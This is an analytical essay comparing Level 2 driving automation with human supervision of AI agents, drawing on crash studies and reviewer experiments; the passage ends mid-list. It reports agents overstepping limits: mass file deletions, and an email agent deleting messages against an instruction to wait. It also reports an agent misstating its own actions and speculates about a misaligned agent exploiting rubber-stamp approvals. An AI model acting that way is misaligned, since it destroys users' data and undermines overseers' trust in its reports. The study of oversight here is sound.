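# Does the danger of partial driving automation carry over to supervised software agents?

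## Partial automation in cars and supervised software agents

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered it, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS (2024), a research group funded by American insurers. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long distrusted this arrangement. In its strongest form, their worry is that automation that works well enough for the supervisor to stop paying attention, but not well enough to run unsupervised, is more dangerous than either less or more automation. We can call this claim the partial-automation trap.

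Software now has an arrangement that looks much the same. An AI agent writes code, runs commands or operates a web browser, and a person approves its actions, watches them or checks them later. Whether the trap applies to that person depends on what it consists of and how much of it researchers have confirmed in cars.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, quotes the full definition of Level 2, officially called Partial Driving Automation. A Level 2 system handles steering, acceleration and braking. The driver does everything else "at all times": watches for hazards, supervises the system, decides when to switch it on or off, and takes over the whole driving task immediately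 when needed. A car meets the definition if it can stay centered in its lane while adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman stresses that a Level 2 system is not required to warn the driver before it fails. The driver has to notice the problem and take over. A Level 3 system drives by itself under limited conditions and must ask the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, so the driver may look away until then. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human supervision within certain places and operating conditions.

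Under the SAE standard, however, a level reflects the manufacturer's design intent rather than the car's skill. A car that turns at junctions and stops for red lights stays at Level 2 as long as its maker holds a human responsible for safety. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is at Level 2. Koopman notes that an advanced Level 2 car may be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi, and the trap ought to be at its worst in these very capable cars.

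### The chain of causes

Partial driving automation becomes dangerous when it works reliably for a long time and the driver, who has nothing to correct, stops paying close attention. The automation then fails in some rare way, without an alarm. The driver has only seconds to act, and a person whose mind has wandered may need longer than that just to understand the situation. The car hits something, and the collision can't be undone.

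Koopman illustrates the loss of attention with a hypothetical car that drives through a series of stop signs. If the car stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one or will switch the feature off. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, few drivers will be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth. This loss of attention is usually called automation complacency.

Two crashes in 2024 show the whole sequence, though other factors complicate the second. In San Antonio and, eight days later, in Philadelphia, Ford cars running BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles on interstate highways, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered just before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.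 The NTSB (2026) also faulted Ford's driver monitoring, which failed to detect glances away from the road. But the Philadelphia driver was intoxicated and probably using a phone, and the NTSB listed alcohol first in its statement of probable cause. That driver might well have crashed an ordinary car. Ford pointed out that the investigators found no equipment failures in BlueCruise, as reported by Skores (2026) in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

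People who invoke the trap tend to treat two claims as one. The decay claim is that supervision decays as automation improves. The comparison claim is that partial automation is therefore more dangerous than both manual driving and full automation. Koopman makes a small version of the comparison claim when he writes that a car that stops at most traffic lights, but not all, is "arguably more dangerous" than one that stops at none.

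The comparison claim does not follow from the decay claim, as an invented example with stop signs shows. Suppose a poor system misses 500 of every 1,000 signs and a wary driver catches 499 of those misses, so the car misses one sign. If a much better system misses only one sign in 1,000 and a complacent driver doesn't catch it, the car still misses one. It is just as safe as before, even though the driver's attention has collapsed. If the system improves again, to one miss in 10,000, the car becomes ten times safer even though the driver still catches nothing.

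If the automation fails *e* times per thousand miles and the driver catches a share *d* of the failures, then *e* × (1 − *d*) failures get through. Better automation lowers *e* and complacency lowers *d*, so the number that get through can rise or fall. Level 2 is worse than manual driving only if those failures do more harm than the mistakes the driver would have made alone, which can be determined only from crash data.

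### What the evidence from cars supports

The decay claim has broad support. *Unsafe At Any Level* traces it to 1950s research on how poorly people keep up a monitoring task over long periods. More recently, regular users of Level 2 systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla told IIHS that they were more likely to eat or text with the automation on than when driving unassisted, according to CBT News' *IIHS Study*. While Ford was developing BlueCruise, some drivers stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to warnings, according to confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Ford replied that it improved the displays and alerts before launch.

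The habit can persist even when the automation is off. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) recounts that Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's system for years when he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming the system was on, and veered into oncoming traffic.

How far attention falls may depend on design. Some Level 2 systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while others stop centering the car. Based on a survey of 1,260 owners, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* tentatively favors the systems that share the steering. Experiments on rare failures are harder to arrange. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator where the automation silently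 steered towards a motorcyclist. The failure occurred in every automated trial, and the researchers had told the drivers to expect trouble. This was a reasonable way to study how people intervene, which was their aim, but it cannot reproduce an unexpected failure after long reliable use.

The comparison claim has much weaker support. The main crash-rate studies of Level 2 cars show no clear harm or benefit. They come from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims. Both studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017.

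HLDI published the first of these studies in 2021. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which act only when a crash threatens, had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than Rogues without them. Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. On the BMWs and Minis, the same two features were associated with 13% fewer of these claims, and with 25% fewer when the car also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's Level 2 package was not associated with a significant further reduction.

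Insurance claims include many low-speed scrapes, which could hide an effect on highways. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) therefore used police reports from 17 states. She calculated crashes per mile travelled, counting only the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that Level 2 automation might prevent. At first, the results for the Rogue seemed to show a benefit. Compared with cars that had no crash-avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower with warning and emergency braking, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist.

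But the apparent gain from ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slow roads, where the lane centering barely works and few drivers would switch it on, so something else about those cars or their owners must explain it. Headlights are one possible explanation, since the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the differences were greatest in the dark. Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departures in the BMWs. She left out their rear-end crashes because BMW fitted a more capable emergency brake to cars with adaptive cruise control. That brake may also account for that 25%.

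I would not read these results as a clean bill of health for Level 2.

The data record whether a car had the system but not whether it was on when the car crashed, and most drivers use it only occasionally. Occasional use would make a real rise in danger as hard to detect as a real benefit. The cars are also old, and their systems required hands on the wheel. A comparison of GM cars with and without the hands-free Super Cruise system, which Cicchino reviews, also found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

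Newer figures do not fill the gap. Mazda's *New Study Shows Strong, Compounding Safety Benefits* (2026) publicises an HLDI analysis in which the fullest bundle of features was associated with 39% fewer property-damage claims. Lane centering is not among the listed features, so the result concerns crash avoidance rather than Level 2 automation. Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its automation was suspected to be on, against more than half a billion miles of use. These figures do not give a usable crash rate, because no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash and manufacturers may never hear of some crashes.

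IIHS staff differ in emphasis. In 2024 David Harkey, the institute's president, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. In 2026 he said such systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he still worried about distraction (WTOP News, *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out*). His colleague Jessica Jermakian was less positive in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, where she saw no benefit in the data and more distracted drivers.

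Fully automated cars appear to do better. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. They had to judge from written descriptions which of Waymo's incidents an ordinary person would have reported. The sample was 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, and Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the data were limited, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

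This study supports at most half of the comparison claim, because it compares Level 4 cars with human drivers in general, not with Level 2 cars. A Waymo is also a different machine from a Level 2 car, built to drive without supervision. A Level 2 car without its driver would do far worse than either a Waymo or a supervised Level 2 car.

### Bainbridge's argument

The claim that automation erodes operators' skills is older than automated driving. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial control systems. *Ironies of Agentic AI*, by the technology writer Matthew Reinbold (2025), summarises the paper and applies it to AI. Designers automate to replace human control, planning and problem solving, but Bainbridge argued that the human operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. The operator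 keeps the tasks that the designer could not automate, such as handling emergencies and diagnosing faults, and has to watch over a process that rarely needs help. The operator's skill fades because the machine now does the daily work that kept them in practice. When the machine fails, a person out of practice must therefore take on the hardest part of the job. This argument doesn't depend on speed or a collision, so it applies to software more easily than the other dangers of partial driving automation do.

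### Three ways to supervise an agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. For example, an agent might edit a file in a folder of code or click a button in a web browser. A supervised agent is one that acts while a person approves, watches or reviews its work.

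Approving, watching and reviewing are quite different jobs, though one session can mix all three. A person who approves each action answers approval prompts, in which the agent asks permission and waits for a reply. (Under a setting called auto-approve, the agent acts without asking each time.) A person who watches follows the agent's steps on the screen and interrupts when something looks wrong. In asynchronous review, a person lets the agent finish and then checks the result whenever they choose, for instance by reading a set of code changes before adding them to a shared project.

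Of the ways to supervise a software agent, only watching and interrupting has a real counterpart in a Level 2 car. A car cannot wait for permission before each turn of the wheel, and a driver cannot inspect a finished journey and reject it. A person who stops paying attention while approving an agent's actions also keeps clicking yes, rather than doing nothing as an inattentive driver does.

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences to an agent that leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs permission for a consequential action. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency stop. These levels do not match the SAE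 levels for cars. The collaborator, at the second level, has little in common with a driver at SAE Level 2.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can run the same model at any of the five levels. This considerably changes the comparison with cars, where partial and full automation involve different machines and the fully automated one is safer because it is a better machine. A user who switches on an agent's auto-approve gets the same machine with less supervision, which is closer to leaving a Level 2 car to drive unsupervised than to riding in a Waymo. Feng and colleagues do allow for exceptions, such as material so complex that the user's corrections would introduce errors, or a sealed test environment where mistakes can't affect anything outside it.

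### The analogy and an objection to it

Reinbold argues most directly that the old worry about automation applies to agents. He expects people to supervise decisions whose logic they cannot see, and to step in at the limits of the AI's abilities, where their own skills are least practiced. He draws his comparisons mostly from pilots and plant operators. In a later note, he quotes the programmer Brian Marick's complaint, prompted by self-driving vehicles, that "even trained humans are really bad at staying focused". Reinbold suggests training, simulation, regular manual work, and automation that fails in obvious ways as remedies.

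He makes these predictions by analogy and offers no measurements of people supervising agents. He expects intervention to become harder the more people delegate, not to be hardest at intermediate levels of delegation, so he makes the decay claim but not the comparison claim. Feng and colleagues do not make the comparison claim either. They worry that disengaged users will rubber-stamp approvals, and that a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, might exploit this to gain more autonomy, but they list these as open questions.

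The analogy may not hold when an agent's mistake can be stopped or partly reversed, as in one of Reinbold's own jokes. Someone asks an agent to buy lunch for a seaside outing, and it sends 48 pounds of frozen shrimp to the office. Supervision failed, but the user might have cancelled the order before the courier left, and could probably have got some of the money back.

*Unsafe At Any Level* objects to the whole practice of sorting automation into levels, arguing that the SAE levels describe what the machine can do and leave out how human and machine work together. It asks the reader to imagine a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions. You know only that your teammate may become unable to go on, that you must then take over without warning and finish the job, and that any failure will be your fault. Level 2 puts the driver in this position, since it automates whatever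 the technology permits and assumes that a human can do the rest.

The objection is weaker against Feng and colleagues, who start from the user's role and ask at each level how the user can exercise control, but it still applies. Calling the user an "approver" establishes who signs off, but not whether the prompt explains what a command will do, or whether the tenth prompt in an hour looks just like the first. Two agents at the same level could therefore differ greatly in how well they let users catch a mistake.

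### The questions that decide the transfer

It is more useful, then, to take the causal chain apart and ask of each link whether it holds for software.

- **Is there time?** A driver's time budget, the interval between the first sign of a problem and the moment after which harm can no longer be prevented, is a matter of seconds. An approval prompt will wait all afternoon, but a command that is already running may not.
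- **Are errors found?** A driver who looks up can usually see the stopped car ahead. A mistake in code may be a silent defect, one that sets off no visible failure, so that only inspection or a targeted test will find it. Extra time is worth little if the detection share, the fraction of the agent's errors that the supervisor finds before they do harm, stays low.
- **Can they be undone?** A user can often restore a file from a saved copy. An email to a customer is another matter.
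- **Does supervision last?** If people approve more and read less as an agent earns their trust, Bainbridge's argument holds for software even where nothing is urgent.
- **Does it scale?** A Level 2 driver watches one car. A person with several agents at work has to divide the same attention among all of them, and may have less left for each than the driver has for the road.

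## Time to intervene before harm is done

A supervisor can prevent harm only if the time to notice a problem, plus the time to understand it, plus the time to act, is less than the time budget:

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < time budget

The time to act includes the time the action takes to work, since a car keeps moving for a while after the driver brakes.

The driver of a Level 2 car can fail to intervene in time for two reasons. Human reactions may be too slow for the few seconds available, which is how people often explain the danger, or the driver may take too long to notice the problem, however fast they react once they do. These two reasons have different implications for software, where a supervisor often has far more than a few seconds.

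### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from a warning, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres.

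The 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, of which they used about 20 seconds, so it has little to do with slow reflexes. In studies that compared short and long time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds more on average when given the long one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between how fast drivers can act and how fast they feel they need to. With time to spare, drivers check the mirrors and settle into a good driving position first.

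Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, probably in large part because moving the arms back to the wheel is slow. Drivers who had already been through one takeover in the same experiment responded a second faster the next time. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages may understate how long a driver would take to respond to a rare failure after months of uneventful use.

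For Level 2 systems alone, the mean response time was 2.14 seconds. This is only a rough guide to real Level 2 driving, because nearly all the experiments took place in simulators and most of the 520 averages come from trials with an explicit takeover request, which a Level 2 car need not give. In studies that compared responses with and without a request, the request cut response time by 0.58 seconds.

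Average takeover times are also a poor guide to collision risk, because that risk depends on the slowest responses and the averages leave out participants who never reacted at all. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) emphasise the same problem in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, mainly about Level 3 driving. Takeover times typically have a long tail, so a time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for a significant minority.

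A driver also needs time to complete the manoeuvre after first touching the brake. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer for everything after it. The researchers whose experiments they compare recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the speed and the situation. On average, these budgets left a buffer of 6.00 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so the reaction accounts for less than a third of the time that a comfortable takeover needs. This is a rough average over ten studies that used different speeds and standards of success, but it suggests that cutting reaction times by tenths of a second would achieve little.

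### How long the hazards were visible

If slow reactions were the main cause of Level 2 crashes, most hazards would have appeared too late for anyone to respond. The best evidence on this comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, which investigated Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The largest group consists of 211 frontal crashes, in which the Tesla ran into something in its path. For 109 of these, investigators had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact:

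| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to intervene. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with records of how the driver responded, the driver never braked or braked less than a second before the crash.

Figures from an earlier stage of the investigation, reported by Fortune (2022), support the same conclusion. In crashes into emergency vehicles where video was available, drivers should have seen the vehicle an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, on average. Drivers watching the road therefore had several seconds to intervene, but relying on the system to hand over control left no useful time.

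Drivers take two to three seconds on average to take over, so these numbers suggest that the main problem in most of the frontal crashes was that drivers didn't notice the hazard in time. Some crashes with five seconds' warning may still have been hard to avoid, since five seconds is the bottom of the range that researchers recommend for a takeover. However, those recommendations allow for people who were busy with something else, and a Level 2 driver should already be watching the road.

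A stopped truck ten seconds ahead is a visible hazard, but it isn't yet a sign that the automation has failed. A driver who expects the car to brake by itself may watch the truck the whole way and lose several seconds waiting for the car to respond. This driver is slow to understand that the car won't brake, while a driver who is reading a message is slow to notice the truck. The timing condition treats these as different delays, but they can't be told apart from the crash data.

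Drivers had much less time to react in two smaller groups of crashes. In 53 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the car lost its grip on a slippery road and generally left its lane almost immediately. In another 55, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and 43 of these cars crashed less than five seconds later. Fast reactions would have mattered more in both groups, though NHTSA still considered the driver's disengagement, together with the system's design, the key contributor to the second.

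The Tesla figures may also overstate how much inattention matters in other cars. NHTSA called Autopilot an outlier among Level 2 systems because it combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on where it would operate. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it said foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The investigators studied only crashes, so their data leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time.

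The short time to intervene still matters because a driver who looks away for six seconds can miss all the time they had to avoid a crash. If the driver had ten minutes to intervene, the same glance at a phone would be harmless.

### Agents that can wait

Users of software agents often have those ten minutes. An approval prompt has no fixed time limit, and its appearance shows the user when to pay attention. The user can look up an unfamiliar command, ask a colleague, or take a break before responding. In asynchronous review, the user also controls the deadline. A mistake in a set of code changes can't affect customers until somebody releases the code.

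A person watching an agent has less time, but can usually stop it safely. If a coding agent stops partway through a job, the half-edited files stay as they are and the user can fix them later. A car cannot simply stop on a motorway, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, as both BlueCruise crashes showed.

This difference affects the skill a supervisor needs as well as the time they have. A driver who interrupts the automation usually has to take over its job at once, since somebody has to steer. A user who interrupts an agent can leave the job undone, so they need to recognise that something is wrong, but don't need to know how to fix it, or even exactly what it is. Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator is in a much better position if the plant can be idle while they look up what to do.

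Having more time doesn't guarantee that people use it well. Drivers with longer time budgets took longer partly because they used the extra seconds to check their surroundings, but a user can click "approve" without reading the prompt. Liang and colleagues find that overly long time budgets can make takeovers worse, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Users might likewise dismiss an approval prompt for an action that seems far from causing any harm.

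### When stopping does harm

Some jobs are dangerous to leave half done. A database migration, for example, changes how a database is organised or moves its records to a new one. If an agent stops in the middle, an online shop may have half its orders in the old format and half in the new, with software that can read only one of them. This is much closer to a driver's takeover, because the supervisor has to work out quickly what the agent has done, then finish or reverse the migration while the shop is down.

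Engineers can often avoid the problem by grouping changes into a transaction, which many databases support. A transaction either completes in full or has no effect, so an interruption leaves the old data intact. But a large migration may run in many separate batches, or involve two systems that can't share a transaction. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on how somebody set up the job before the agent started.

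Waiting for approval can also cause harm when events outside the computer continue in the meantime. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, on agents that investigate security alerts. If such an agent decides wrongly, it may block legitimate customers or let an attacker into the network. An approval prompt prevents the agent from locking out customers by mistake, but if the alert is genuine, the attacker can continue until someone responds.

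In the same article, Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, says he is happy for an agent to scan his LinkedIn messages or track the news while he sleeps, but is not sure he would let it answer customer feedback. A sleeping supervisor may not notice a mistake for eight hours. That delay is acceptable if the agent summarizes the news poorly, but far too long if it sends a customer a rude reply.

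### Agents that don't wait

An agent can do damage very quickly once a command is running. In September 2026, a developer claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of their working files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The claim is based on a single Reddit post that has since been deleted.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last one had to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location. These pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to.

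At a steady rate, this is about 470 files per second. A supervisor who stopped the agent after 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time for drivers, would still have lost almost 1,300 files, and one who took half a minute would have lost about 14,000. A driver who brakes in time can prevent all the harm, but here the harm began with the first file and grew, so a supervisor could only limit it.

Yet 103 seconds is a very long time in driving, and reaction speed was probably not the main obstacle. The cleanup was supposed to delete around 7,300 files, so a stream of deletions on the screen would have looked normal, and the supervisor would have had to realise that some of them were in the wrong place. An approval prompt would have given the supervisor time to check, but the command may well have named only the test folder and not the junctions inside it that made the command dangerous.

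Sebastien Guillemot, another developer, did try to intervene. He had asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, the folder that holds his own files. The test correctly identified the directory as dangerous to delete, but the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable name, so it deleted the directory anyway. Guillemot stopped the process too late, though he later recovered most of his data. An even faster deletion, at the software company PocketOS, reportedly took nine seconds.

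In the best-known case of this kind, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails she might archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, a program that people can install on their own computers, started deleting her emails. Yue saw and understood what was happening, but she could not stop the agent from her phone, which delayed her. "I had to RUN to my Mac Mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote, in a post quoted by Goldman.

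Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* states that Yue ended the deletion by killing every process on the machine. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. Either way, a stop button on the phone would have saved some of them. Designers can shorten the time it takes to stop an agent much more easily than they can speed up human reactions.

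Yue's explanation of the failure also shows a weakness in the idea that agents can wait. The setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. She believed her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction, but she was not certain this was the whole cause.

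A supervisor therefore reliably has unlimited time to intervene only if the software enforces the wait, rather than the agent simply being told to wait. An instruction is part of the text that the model works from, and it may be lost or not followed. If the email program itself blocks every deletion until the user clicks to approve it, the confirmation prompt will appear even when the model no longer has the instruction.

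### Pausing when the user stops watching

Some browser agents pause when the user stops paying attention. OpenAI built a safeguard of this kind into Operator, a browser agent it launched in January 2025 and later merged into ChatGPT. Its "watch mode" paused Operator on certain sensitive sites, such as email services, if the user became inactive or went to another page.

This is the software counterpart of driver monitoring, with the important advantage that a browser agent can stay on the page and wait. A car that detects an unresponsive driver is still moving and must slow down or reach a safe place. An absent user takes longer to notice a problem, but the waiting agent does no further harm, so the absence doesn't use up the time available to intervene.

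However, both kinds of monitoring measure signs of attention rather than attention itself. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks, and in many of the cases Fortune reported, they had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. Similarly, a user who keeps the agent's page open and moves the mouse now and then could be thinking about something else.

Watch mode doesn't slow down fast actions. Even a user watching the screen can't stop an email after the agent clicks "send", so the agent has to ask for confirmation first. OpenAI trained Operator to do this before significant steps such as sending an email or placing an order, but a safeguard based on training still depends on the model asking every time.

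## Whether people find errors when they review finished work

A supervisor who reviews an agent's finished work can spend a whole afternoon on it, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds to notice a problem. The reviewer ought therefore to catch the kind of error that an inattentive driver misses.

This hope assumes that people who look at an error will recognise it. That is reasonable for driving, where the usual problem is that the driver isn't looking, but much less reasonable for software.

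### What a driver sees and what a reviewer sees

A driver can judge what a car is doing by looking at the road, and has years of practice in doing so. If the car drifts out of its lane, the lane markings show where it should be. If it fails to slow for a stopped truck, the driver needs no special knowledge to recognize the error.

A reviewer often has to work out alone what the code should do. Suppose an agent writes a function that merges overlapping classes in a room's timetable. If one class ends at ten and the next starts at ten, they should stay separate. But the function merges them because it checks whether the second class starts "at or before" the end of the first, instead of "before" it. The two checks differ by a single character, the program runs normally, and most timetables come out right. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to think of back-to-back classes, decide from the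 requirements what should happen to them, and check whether the code does it.

Many software errors are far easier to see. A program that crashes is as obvious as a car in the wrong lane, and Yue could see that her emails were disappearing. Cars can also make mistakes that the driver can't see, such as keeping to a speed limit that ended a mile back. But coding agents can run their own code and try again when it fails, so many obvious failures are gone before a person reviews the work, and the remaining errors tend to look like correct code.

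### An experiment with silent defects

The timetable mistake comes from *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), an experiment on how well people check a coding agent's work. Thirty-six participants each had six short programming tasks in Python. For each task, they read a list of requirements and asked the agent to write a single function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent about it. Before they could submit the code, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers told them the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

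The researchers had planted the agent's mistakes. Each participant received two correct functions, two that failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem, and two with silent defects that passed the checks. Each of the two rounds included one function of each type, and participants saw their results after the first round.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, they fixed 28, or 39%. They recognised four more but did not fix them, so they detected 45% in total.

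They were also usually confident when they had left the defect in. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the function met all its requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A reviewer who rechecks only when unsure will therefore miss most of these defects.

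Carelessness explains little of this. In all but six of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, but many of them got no further than that:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received a silent defect | 71 |
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
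| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.

In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the function had to add up each member's charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again would not necessarily reveal this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. That test takes seconds to run, but only someone who suspects a problem with refunds will think of it. In five other cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant.

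Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on correcting the code, which people who missed the defect never had to do, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviews find more errors. Tasks that took longer didn't always have higher success rates either. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, where only one in twelve fixed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where nine in twelve did.

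Programming skill seems to matter more than practice with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than infrequent users. Bainbridge's argument is therefore more worrying for review than for interruption, because finding a silent defect takes much of the knowledge needed to write the function. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one regular AI user said their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

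A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. When a silent defect came straight after a function that had failed the checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct function came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). If this holds up, a single correct function is enough to make people less careful again. But the 11 cases came from only six people, so a few weak reviewers could account for the result. Overall, participants fixed roughly four in ten silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

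The 39% figure is specific to this experiment. Most participants were intermediate programmers, and one said the tasks felt low-stakes. Success ranged from 8% on the timetable task to 75% on the refund task, so a different set of defects would have produced a different average. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, perhaps because seeing their results made them more suspicious or because they had more practice. Nobody wrote the functions without an agent, so the experiment can't show whether reviewing lets through more errors than programming by hand.

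Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eye movements and a watch that recorded heart and breathing signals, but neither device reliably showed whether someone was about to miss a defect. Time spent not typing was more informative. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, against 43% for those who missed it. The devices' poor results are discouraging for any software version of driver monitoring, because a reviewer can stare at the faulty line and still think it is correct. Checking whether a driver's eyes are on the road comes closer to measuring what matters for safe driving.

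### Reviewing what a browser agent did

Reviewers can test code by running it, but when an agent has gathered information from websites, they may have only its answer and its record of how it got there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run mostly as part of a Microsoft Research project, of how well people find errors in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites and runs code, and it lists its steps with explanations, summaries and screenshots.

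In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of paying for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

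The information that would have exposed the estimate was somewhere in the record, but participants found the record long and repetitive. Summaries shortened it but risked hiding this kind of detail. The record was also sometimes false. One participant ordering food read that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, though the browser showed only two. Even a suspicious reviewer may not follow up. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

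For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished run:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a written explanation with links to screenshots
- a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

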